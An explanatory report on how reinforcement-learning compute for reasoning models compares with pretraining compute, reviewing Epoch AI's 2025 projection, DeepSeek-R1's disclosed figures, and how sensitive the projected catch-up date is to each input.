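# When reinforcement learning compute catches up with pretraining compute

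## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and how training compute is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers train one in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. RL began as a tiny fraction of total training compute and then grew very fast. OpenAI appears to have scaled it up tenfold between its models o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, projected in 2025 that RL could reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. The date when RL catches up with pretraining is hard to predict because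 it depends on numbers that most developers keep private and on how the two stages are compared. It is easier to explain why RL's growth must then slow. A developer can scale up a million-dollar RL stage tenfold on chips it already has. Once RL is as large as the developer's largest training runs, another tenfold increase would take ten times the chips, so RL then grows about as fast as total training compute.

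### One maths problem, two stages

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. For example, given the opening words of "The sum of the first n odd numbers is n squared," the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Pretraining consists of repeating this adjustment over trillions of tokens, and it produces a *base model*. The base model has learned a good deal of mathematics, but it only continues text, and a plausible continuation of an exam question may well be a wrong answer.

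Now the RL stage. The question is "What is the sum of the first 50 odd numbers?", and the answer on file is 2,500. The model writes 16 separate attempts, the number that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each complete attempt is a *rollout*. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program looks at the final answers and gives 1 to the attempts that end in 2,500 and 0 to the others. Then it compares each attempt with its own group:

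advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, and each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to their advantages. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although generating all 16 attempts still took compute.

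DeepSeek ran this loop on a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions from humans, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later in the run up to 65,536. The model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

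RL is one part of *post-training*, which covers everything a developer does to a base model after pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three post-training methods. The first is supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, much as it imitated documents in pretraining. The second trains the model on human preferences between answers. The third, whose growth this report examines, is RL against rewards that a program can verify, as in the odd-numbers example.

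### Why RL spends so much on writing text

In pretraining the text already exists, so the chips can process all the positions in a passage in parallel. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model has to write the text itself, as attempts at a task, and it writes one token at a time, with a fresh pass through its parameters for each. Every update also changes the model, so attempts by an older version are a poor guide to what the current version gets wrong, and the model has to write new ones. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a bottleneck that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning do not have.

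How much of a bottleneck writing is depends on how long the attempts are. Gholipour and colleagues measured writing at 49% of an average training step's time with fairly short responses, and 58% with longer chains of reasoning. The earlier studies they survey report shares from about 70% to over 90%. At the top end, *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when responses could run to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% at 32,000 or longer. Part of this time is spent waiting, because in the simplest set-up no update can start until the slowest attempt in the batch has finished, and chips that finish early sit idle. Attempts also tend to get longer during training. In one of the *History Rhymes* runs, the average response grew from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 within 320 steps, so steps late in a run can take far longer than steps at the start.

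These are shares of *time*. Shares of arithmetic come out differently, which is one reason to be careful about units.

### FLOP and chip-hours

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a computer, an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training, usually written in shorthand such as 1e24, which means 1 followed by 24 zeros. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. Multiplying it by the running time gives the total.) An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so 1e26 is two orders of magnitude above 1e24.

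*Chip-hours* are the number of AI chips multiplied by the hours they run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours. A chip waiting for a slow attempt to finish adds chip-hours but no FLOP. Converting between the two units therefore requires the chip's peak speed and its *utilisation*, the share of that peak the work achieves.

For pretraining there is a handy shortcut to the FLOP count, which goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

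training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*CWM* (2025), a report on an open coding model, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to change it. This takes about twice as many operations, 4 per parameter, because it needs one calculation for the parameters and another for the inputs to each layer. The total is therefore 6 operations per parameter for each token. The rule leaves out attention, the calculation that relates each token to the ones before it. This calculation is small for short texts and grows with length, so the rule undercounts somewhat when texts are very long.

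DeepSeek-V3, the base for the R1 models, is a good example for estimating training compute because DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives all the inputs. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts" that uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. The estimate therefore uses 37 billion as the parameter count. The model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

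6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

The report also gives the training time, 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, which provides a check on the estimated FLOP. Dividing the estimated FLOP by that time gives about 3.4e14 FLOP per second per chip, or 35% of an H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, which is believable for a large training run. DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, and the percentage is lower when measured against that higher peak. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for the larger version of its model, V4-Pro. The rule gives about 9.7e24 FLOP, three times as much as V3.

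The same accounting applies to RL once generation is included. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which is 2 operations per parameter, and training on that token afterwards takes the usual 6. If the model trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations, even in a run where it takes 80% or 90% of the time, because chips run far below their peak speed during generation. An RL stage can therefore seem small when measured in FLOP but large when measured in chip-hours.

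### What the numbers cost

Money follows from chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this conversion:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H800 has a 16-bit peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, it performs about 1.07e18 FLOP per hour, so at $2 per chip-hour, 1e24 FLOP costs a little under $2 million. The table uses these assumptions throughout.

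*Frontier training compute* is the total FLOP of the largest training runs at a given date. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its data is xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at an estimated 5e26 FLOP. The RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra was much smaller. It took 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, which Epoch AI converts to about 1e23 FLOP.

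| Training compute | Chip-hours | Rough cost | A run of about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 FLOP | 94,000 | $0.2 million | RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra |
| 1e24 FLOP | 940,000 | $2 million | A third of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining |
| 1e25 FLOP | 9.4 million | $19 million | Pretraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| 1e26 FLOP | 94 million | $190 million | A fifth of Grok 4's training |
| 5e26 FLOP | 470 million | $940 million | All of Grok 4's training |

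The dollar column is accurate to within a factor of two or three at best. Denain and Wu assume pretraining utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which puts the cost of 1e24 FLOP anywhere from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, making the same run almost 40% more expensive. Newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic lower the cost. RL costs more per FLOP than the table suggests because its utilisation is lower. These uncertainties matter a great deal once the two stages are within a factor of three of each other, but not much when they differ a thousandfold, as 1e23 and 1e26 FLOP do.

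The table also covers only the *final training run*, the one that produces the released model. DeepSeek put the cost of all of V3's training, from pretraining onward, at $5.576 million, and said this excludes earlier research and trial runs.

### o1, and the missing numbers

RL was part of the recipe for chatbots well before anyone spoke of reasoning models. Lambert traces the standard three-step version, with RL as the last step, to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. It was cheap. In DeepSeek-V3's accounts all of post-training comes to 5,000 chip-hours out of 2.788 million, or 0.2%. (Even that flatters the economy a little, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from the output of an R1 model, and the table of costs has no line for training that model.)

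OpenAI's o1 changed the role of RL in training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME exams with one attempt each, against 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model. It also included a chart showing that o1's accuracy kept rising as the RL stage got more compute. The chart mattered more than the exam results to developers deciding how to allocate their chips, because it suggested that adding RL compute would keep improving models. Its horizontal axis was logarithmic and had no figures, so outsiders could see that more compute helped but not how much OpenAI had used. Epoch AI later guessed that the early OpenAI reasoning models had taken less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from.

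DeepSeek is unusual in publishing enough to work out the compute used for both pretraining and RL. Most frontier developers don't publish parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours for either stage. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a public forecasting question about the first run of 1e27 FLOP, notes that the exact figures are often proprietary. Outsiders therefore have to estimate compute from hardware. The LessWrong forum discussion *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 1e27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, assuming 200,000 H100s, or their equivalent, running for three months in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. These figures give 1.3e27 FLOP, but the number of chips, the three months and the 40% are all assumptions, and halving any one of them halves the result.

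## Epoch AI's 2025 projection and the evidence behind it

In May 2025 Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, published an essay on how much further developers could scale the training behind reasoning models. Hardly any developer had disclosed a figure, so Josh You pieced an answer together from one chart, three open models and a remark by the head of Anthropic. The argument has three inputs:

- Starting level: the RL stage of the leading reasoning models was somewhere near that of DeepSeek-R1, which the essay puts at about 6e23 FLOP.
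- Growth rate: developers would keep scaling RL tenfold every three to five months, as OpenAI seemed to have done between o1 and o3.
- Ceiling: the largest training runs of any kind took more than 1e26 FLOP, and their size was growing about fourfold a year.

Raising RL compute from 6e23 to 1e26 FLOP is an increase of about 170-fold, or a little over two tenfold steps. At the assumed pace, this would take 7 to 11 months if frontier training compute stayed at 1e26 FLOP. Josh You writes that RL could reach the frontier "perhaps within a year", and adds in a footnote that the two will probably converge by 2026. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute. If the total grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months, whereas OpenAI had apparently managed one in four months.

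The ceiling in this argument is frontier training compute, which can be far above the pretraining compute of the model being trained with RL. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used 3.3e24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the 1e26 FLOP frontier. A developer with a base model of that size would match its pretraining compute when its RL compute still had to grow about thirtyfold to reach the frontier. The claim that RL overtakes pretraining by 2026 is therefore different from the essay's claim, and usually easier to satisfy.

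The projection is also about compute. Some press coverage treated it as a claim about performance, as if the gains were growing tenfold every few months. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* distinguished the two. Epoch AI's essay connects them, but more loosely than that coverage did. In OpenAI's charts, accuracy rises by roughly the same amount each time RL compute increases tenfold, much as it does in pretraining. If that pattern holds, a tenfold increase in compute will improve accuracy by about as much after the catch-up as before it, but the increase will take five times as long. This is why Josh You thinks progress in reasoning models may slow down too.

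### The chart behind "tenfold"

OpenAI showed the chart briefly, without explanation, in the livestream that introduced o3. It plots accuracy on AIME against training compute for successive versions of o1 and o3. On the chart, the final o3 has ten times the training compute of the final o1. The chart doesn't specify whether "training compute" means all of a model's training or only the RL stage.

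Writing for Epoch AI, Josh You interprets the chart's compute axis as RL compute alone, for two reasons. First, the earliest version of o1 on the chart has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solves about 25% of the problems. If the axis showed total compute and o3 had taken 1e26 FLOP, that early o1 would have taken 1e22 FLOP, about a three-hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. A score of 25% from such a small run is hard to believe, since GPT-4o solved only 12% of the 2024 problems after a full pretraining run. Second, OpenAI would have had to train a whole series of o1 versions on top of barely started pretraining runs, which would be odd.

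OpenAI's written announcement supports this reading. OpenAI (2025) said on 16 April that it had retraced the scaling path of pretraining, "this time in RL", with an order of magnitude more training compute and an order of magnitude more reasoning when the model answers a question. It also taught o3 to use tools such as web search and Python. o3's better scores therefore have several causes, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the extra RL contributed.

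The factor of ten looks fairly solid, but the growth rate also depends on the length of time, which varies with the dates chosen. The essay uses four months, from o1's full release in December 2024 to o3's release in April 2025. But OpenAI had published o1's results and released a preview in September 2024, which would make the interval seven months. It had also announced o3 by January 2025, well before releasing it. None of these is the date a training run finished.

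The choice of interval matters a great deal because the growth compounds. Tenfold every three months is 10,000-fold a year, while tenfold every five months is about 250-fold and tenfold every seven months about 50-fold. The essay's "3-5 months" is a single interval with a month's allowance on either side, not a range across several observations. A single interval also can't show whether growth is steady. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, and how fast its RL runs grew before o1 is unknown. Josh You points out that it isn't known how OpenAI measures training compute for these models. The tenfold increase could therefore be in FLOP or in chip time.

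### DeepSeek-R1: the estimate and the bill

The chart gives only a ratio. For an absolute level, the essay relies mostly on DeepSeek-R1, whose benchmark scores were close to o1's. The figure of 6e23 FLOP comes from Ege Erdil, in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, which followed the model's release in January 2025. Erdil estimated how many tokens R1-Zero wrote during its RL run, and multiplied by the cost of each:

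8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

2.1 trillion tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6e23 FLOP

The 8 operations per parameter cover writing a token and then learning from it. Erdil allows 4 for writing, double the usual 2, because DeepSeek-V3's attention mechanism takes a lot of compute on long texts. The backward pass takes another 4. (The standard count, 2 for writing and 6 for training, also totals 8.) The result is a little under 20% of V3's pretraining compute, which would have cost about $1 million if the chips had been used as fully as in pretraining.

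Erdil read the number of steps and the average answer length off figures in DeepSeek's paper. The paper didn't state how many questions went into each step or how many answers the model wrote to each question, so Erdil took 1,024 questions and 64 answers from earlier DeepSeek work and called this the biggest uncertainty in the calculation. Erdil thought it "quite plausible" that the true number of questions per step was 512, which would halve the result.

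DeepSeek later published the missing numbers. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), came out in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives batch sizes, chip-hours and costs, and shows that the batch was far smaller than Erdil had assumed.

| R1-Zero's RL run | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's figures |
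|---|---|---|
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Chip-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | about $1 million | $202,000 |
| FLOP | 6e23 | 6e21 to 1.6e22 (recalculated) |

The recalculated FLOP figure uses Erdil's formula with DeepSeek's batch size and number of steps. Its range assumes an average answer length of 4,000 tokens at the low end and 10,000 at the high end. These lengths seem reasonable, since the reasoning examples that DeepSeek collected later in the project averaged about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 7,400 in code.

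The chip-hours alone are enough to rule out the original estimate. Erdil took an H800's peak speed to be 1.5e15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed 101,000 chip-hours yield at most 5.5e23 FLOP, with every chip running flat out from start to finish. (A faster version of the H800 would have needed to run at about 85% of its 8-bit peak, which is no more believable for a run that spends much of its time writing text.)

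Erdil's estimate was about five times too high in dollars and 40 to 100 times too high in FLOP. The errors differ because the chips were much less busy than Erdil assumed. The recalculated FLOP are 1% to 3% of the 8-bit peak Erdil used, or 2% to 4% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Erdil had considered a utilisation of about 5%, at which the estimated run would have used as much chip time as V3's pretraining, but dismissed it as unrealistic. Utilisation was probably low because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time on 512 chips. Each chip therefore handled only 16 answers, and fewer once the short ones had finished, which left much of its arithmetic capacity idle.

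R1-Zero's RL compute was well below 20% of V3's pretraining compute, whether measured in FLOP or chip-hours. It was 0.2% to 0.5% in FLOP and 3.8% in chip-hours. Adding the 41,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek lists for R1 itself raises the second figure to 5.3%.

At the essay's pace, a starting level 40 to 100 times lower adds another five to ten months to the projection. Starting the calculation from o3 can partly offset this, because R1 was a stand-in for o1 and o3 had ten times o1's RL compute. Ten times the recalculated figure is 6e22 to 1.6e23 FLOP, between a quarter and a tenth of the level in the essay.

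All of this assumes that o1's RL stage resembled R1's, which is a guess. Josh You thinks o1 was probably the larger model, because it cost much more to run, and RL on a larger model takes more compute per token. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 and DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1, although Erdil attributes most of that difference to profit margins. Either company's RL could have been more efficient, since DeepSeek had fewer chips and so more reason to save compute, while OpenAI had been working on the method for longer.

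### Two models that learned from other models

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had scores comparable to those of R1 and o1. Nvidia gave the length of its RL stage as 140,000 H100-hours, which Epoch AI converts at 1e15 operations per second and 30% utilisation:

140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.5e23 FLOP

Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4e25 FLOP to pretrain, so the RL stage added about 0.4%. The weak point in this estimate is the assumed 30% utilization, which is typical of large-scale training, but Josh You warns that RL may differ. At R1-Zero's 2% to 4% utilization, the same chip-hours would yield only 1e22 to 2e22 FLOP. The essay argues that RL was "probably not many orders of magnitude behind" the frontier based on two models above 1e23 FLOP, R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra. R1 turned out to be well below that, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra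 may be too.

RL was also a late step in a long process. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia's report on the model, describes how the company cut Llama from 405 billion parameters to 253 billion to make it faster, then trained it on another 153 billion tokens to recover the lost quality. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that extra training took at least 2.3e23 FLOP, more than the RL stage. Nvidia then fine-tuned the model on a large collection of examples, including nearly four million with written-out reasoning, most of them from DeepSeek-R1. RL on mathematics and science problems came next, followed by a short stage on instruction following and human preferences. Nvidia considers RL crucial because it let the model surpass its teacher, but the model had already learned to reason from the teacher's examples.

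Microsoft's model is a more extreme case. The essay calls it Phi-4-reasoning, but according to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) that model had supervised fine-tuning only, and Microsoft applied RL to make a second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The RL run lasted 90 steps on 32 H100s, with 8 attempts at each of 64 mathematics problems per step. Josh You judged the average length of an attempt by eye from a graph, at 10,000 tokens:

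90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens

6 × 14 billion parameters × 460 million tokens ≈ 4e19 FLOP

Including the compute used for generation raises this to about 5e19 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute. The graph is a rough guide, but even attempts at the maximum length of about 31,000 tokens would only triple the result. The fine-tuning before RL covered 16 billion tokens and took 1.3e21 FLOP, more than 30 times the compute of the RL stage. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the reasoning in the fine-tuning examples. Despite using so little compute, the 90 steps of RL raised the model's AIME score by more than 10%, and further steps brought no more improvement.

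Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Llama-Nemotron Ultra both reason well, but the compute used in their RL stages differs by a factor of between roughly 200 and 4,000, so benchmark scores are a poor guide to RL compute. A developer can use very little RL if another model has already learned to reason and can supply training examples. OpenAI had no such model when it trained o1, so the RL compute used for these two models can't set an upper limit on what o1 needed.

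### Amodei's million dollars

The remaining clue is from January 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every company was still spending little on the RL stage, and that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He added that companies were working fast to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

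Josh You isn't sure whether the two small figures in Amodei's remark refer to actual models or are an illustration, so he uses the remark mainly as an upper limit on RL compute. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 3e24 FLOP and cost about $6 million. At that price, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 1e26 FLOP, and Amodei evidently thought that no RL stage had come close to that.

The figures of $0.1 million to $1 million have held up well, since DeepSeek later put the cost of the whole R1 project, from R1-Zero onwards, at $294,000. They are less helpful as a measure of FLOP. A million dollars buys about 5e23 FLOP at V3's pretraining price, but only 3e22 to 8e22 at what seems to have been R1-Zero's price. The remark is therefore consistent with starting levels of compute that differ by a factor of about ten.

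Amodei also wrote that R1 and o1 "appear to be at similar scale". This is the most direct statement linking the two models, and Amodei runs a company that does the same kind of training. But he presented it as his best understanding, and he had no access to OpenAI's or DeepSeek's records.

### The essay's own doubts

Josh You lists several ways the projection could go wrong. Developers may not be able to find, write or generate enough difficult and varied problems to sustain tenfold increases. It was also unclear how well training on mathematics and code would carry over to less clear-cut work. If it carried over badly, developers would have less reason to pay for the next tenfold increase.

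A developer may need to run many experiments in parallel to find out which RL problems and scoring methods work, and these use chips that could otherwise go to the final training run. Epoch AI's estimates cover only the final run. Josh You expects this research overhead to shrink as RL training matures, but if it stays high, the compute used for a released model's RL stage may level off below what the developer's chips could support.

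The compute estimates also depend on what counts as "reasoning training". Nvidia and Microsoft fine-tuned their models on synthetic examples written by reasoning models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus used about 1.3e21 FLOP for reasoning training if the term includes learning from such examples, but about 4e19 if it means RL alone. Josh You counts only RL because it is probably the main source of improvement at the frontier, but admits to being "not too sure about this".

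Progress in reasoning models might not slow even if RL compute catches up with pretraining compute on schedule, because better data and algorithms, rather than more compute, may have produced most of the progress so far. Comparing o1 with o3 can't settle this, since OpenAI could have changed its data and methods between the two models as well as the amount of compute.

Despite these doubts, Josh You thinks o3 was very likely not at the limit of either scale or capability, because Amodei and researchers at OpenAI were confident of going much further. They know things that outsiders don't, including how the next models are doing. But they also have products to sell and money to raise, so their confidence is better evidence that they intended to scale up RL than that scaling would keep working.

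### Other projections from 2025

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a similar projection in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* on 2 May 2025. Greenblatt guessed that o3's RL had used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. The comparison is in chip time, so it includes the hours that RL wastes. Greenblatt thought AI companies could scale RL to about 30 times o3's level with the chips they already had. That is one and a half tenfold steps, which would take six months at the pace in Josh You's essay.

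Greenblatt's guess implies much more compute for o3 than the R1 figures do. The largest runs of 2025 used between 1e26 FLOP and the 5e26 of Grok 4, and a thirtieth of that is 3e24 to 1.7e25. Ten times R1-Zero's chip-hours, converted at 30% utilisation to match Greenblatt's unit, is about 1e24. Greenblatt's guess is roughly 3 to 17 times higher, but it gives much the same timing as the essay because the essay started from an R1 figure that was too high.

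Greenblatt expected the ceiling to grow more slowly, by about 3.5-fold a year, with spending rising 2.6-fold and the computing that each dollar buys rising 1.35-fold. Epoch AI's measured trend at the time was 4.5-fold a year, but part of that came from training runs getting longer, which Greenblatt didn't expect to continue. The immediate limit on RL was the number of useful training tasks. Companies were adding these quickly, so Greenblatt expected RL to catch up with the available compute "pretty soon".

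According to Greenblatt, developers shifted to RL partly because larger pretraining runs seemed to bring disappointing gains. In a later LessWrong comment, Greenblatt (2025) reported more evidence, "or at least rumors", that pretraining was still bringing worthwhile gains. If so, developers had less reason to move compute from pretraining to RL.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a SemiAnalysis article of 8 June, Patel and AJ (2025) wrote that laboratories generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining, and asked what was stopping it from matching and then exceeding pretraining. They gave no date for when this would happen. They put the compute going into RL that year at tens of thousands of chips. That suggests a much higher starting level than R1's, since 20,000 chips running for a month provide 14.6 million chip-hours, a hundred times the total for the R1 project. But Patel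 and AJ didn't say how long the chips ran, or how much of the work was experiments rather than final training runs.

Patel and AJ also had a different view of the ceiling on RL compute. Pretraining needs tens of thousands of chips working together, but the chips that generate attempts for RL can be spread across several sites and used between other jobs. They knew of at least one laboratory that generated synthetic training data on idle chips that normally served customers. If RL can use spare capacity like this, the size of the largest pretraining cluster isn't a hard limit on it.

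Patel and AJ reproduced a picture by OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts in which RL outgrows pretraining, and captioned it "Where the labs want to go." Like Amodei's remark about billions of dollars, the picture is evidence of what developers were aiming for, but it gives no date for reaching that goal.

The broad agreement between these projections is weaker support than it looks, because Greenblatt took the tenfold increase from the same OpenAI chart as Josh You, and Patel and AJ gave no growth rate of their own. In mid-2025, the case for a catch-up within about a year therefore depended on one increase between two models from a single company.

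## How the catch-up date is calculated and what changes it most

RL compute catches up with a target once its faster growth has closed the gap between them, and four numbers determine when that happens. RL compute starts at R0 FLOP and grows tenfold every m months. The target starts at F0 FLOP and grows g-fold a year. In Epoch AI's 2025 essay the target is frontier training compute. After t years, the two quantities are:

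RL compute = R0 × 10^(12t ÷ m)

target = F0 × g^t

Setting them equal, taking logarithms to base 10 and solving for t gives the wait in years:

t = log10(F0 ÷ R0) ÷ (12 ÷ m − log10 g)

A base-10 logarithm counts factors of ten, so every term is a number of orders of magnitude:

- log10(F0 ÷ R0) is the gap at the start. If the target is 1,000 times RL compute, the gap is 3.
- 12 ÷ m is what RL compute gains in a year. Growing tenfold every four months means gaining 3.
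- log10 g is what the target gains in a year. Growing fourfold means gaining 0.6.

The wait until RL compute catches up is the gap divided by the speed at which it closes. If RL compute grows no faster than the target, the gap never closes. For example, RL compute that takes 20 months or more to grow tenfold never catches up with a target that grows fourfold a year.

### The 2025 case

Epoch AI's inputs were R0 = 6e23, F0 = 1e26 and g = 4, with m between 3 and 5. The target is 167 times the starting level, a gap of 2.22 orders of magnitude. For m = 4:

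2.22 ÷ (3 − 0.60) = 0.93 years, or about 11 months

The wait is about 8 months at the fastest pace (m = 3) and 15 months at the slowest (m = 5). Counting from DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025, RL reaches the frontier in about September 2025 at the fastest pace, December 2025 at the middle one and spring 2026 at the slowest. Josh You, writing in May 2025, didn't say when the count starts. Starting it that month moves all three dates four months later, to between January and August 2026.

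RL would take 7 to 11 months to catch up with a frontier fixed at 1e26 FLOP, and the frontier's growth adds only one to four months to that. But RL compute has to grow much more to catch up with a moving frontier. At the middle pace, it catches up at 3.6e26 FLOP, which requires a 600-fold increase instead of a 167-fold one.

Josh You also gave a rougher estimate that growth in RL compute could slow "within a year or so" if it is less than three orders of magnitude below the frontier. By the formula, a gap of exactly three orders of magnitude takes 11 to 20 months to close, so his estimate is somewhat early for gaps near that size.

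### Which inputs matter

The table shows how many months RL compute would take to catch up with pretraining compute at five rates of RL growth. The second column uses Epoch AI's inputs, and each column to its right changes one of them.

| RL compute grows tenfold every | Epoch AI's inputs | R0 ten times lower | F0 = 5e26 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 months | 11 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
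| 5 months | 15 | 22 | 19 | 16 |
| 7 months | 24 | 35 | 32 | 26 |
| 12 months | 67 | 97 | 88 | 89 |

At the paces Josh You assumed, a tenfold error in the starting level moves the catch-up date by only 3.5 to 7 months, because RL closes a tenfold gap in that time. Based on DeepSeek's later figures, R1-Zero's RL used roughly 1e22 FLOP, one-sixtieth of the essay's starting level. Starting from that lower figure lengthens the wait at the middle pace from 11 months to 20, which moves the catch-up from December 2025 to September 2026.

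The growth rate matters much more than the starting level. The 7-month row measures OpenAI's tenfold increase from the o1 preview in September 2024 instead of the full release in December. That choice alone more than doubles the wait, from 11 months to 24. If RL compute grows only tenfold a year, the wait is 5.6 years. At that rate, a tenfold error in the starting level moves the date by 30 months.

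The slower RL compute grows, the more an error in any other estimate shifts the catch-up date, because the gap closes more slowly. If RL compute grows tenfold a year and frontier compute grows fourfold, RL gains 1 order of magnitude a year and the frontier gains 0.6, so the gap closes by only 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for frontier growth is fourfold to sixfold a year. Across that interval, catching up takes 5.6 to 10 years if RL compute grows tenfold a year, but 11 to 12 months if it grows tenfold every four months.

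The timing of a slowdown also matters. Suppose RL compute grows tenfold between January and May 2025, as on the middle line, and only tenfold a year after that. It then reaches the frontier at the end of 2028. If the fast growth lasts another four months, to September 2025, the date is spring 2027. Each extra four months at the fast pace brings the catch-up forward by about 20 months. Being wrong about o1's compute by a factor of ten shifts the forecast by a few months, while being wrong about whether the o1-to-o3 pace lasted until the summer or the autumn of 2025 could shift it by more than a year.

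The frontier's starting level affects the date less. The essay gives it only as "more than 1e26". Epoch AI's list of the largest models puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6e26 FLOP, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26 and GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25. The Grok-3 figure is the most reliable because it is based on training time and hardware, while the Opus 4 figure is speculative. Depending on which model is taken as the frontier, catching up takes 10 to 14 months at the middle pace. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size moves the date by less than two months.

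### Three different targets

"Catching up" can mean that reinforcement learning compute reaches the compute of the largest training run anywhere, reaches the pretraining compute of the same model, or exceeds the pretraining compute of one base model that the developer keeps using. The dates differ greatly between these definitions, and this table shows the wait in months for each.

| Target | F0 | g | R0 = 6e23, tenfold every 4 months | R0 = 1e22, tenfold every 4 months | R0 = 1e22, tenfold a year |
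|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run anywhere | 1e26 | 4 | 11 | 20 | 121 |
| Own pretraining, each new base model larger | 3.3e24 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 76 |
| Own pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 kept as the base | 3.3e24 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Own pretraining, GPT-4o kept as the base | 3.8e25 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 43 |

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate put R1's RL compute at about 20% of the pretraining compute of its own base model, DeepSeek-V3, so RL needed less than a tenfold increase to match it. At the assumed pace, a successor would have reached parity within about four months, even with a larger base model. But if R1-Zero took 1e22 FLOP, its RL compute was only 0.3% of pretraining, and the wait is about a year. The error in the starting level adds nine months, as it did in the comparison with frontier pretraining, but here those months are most of the wait.

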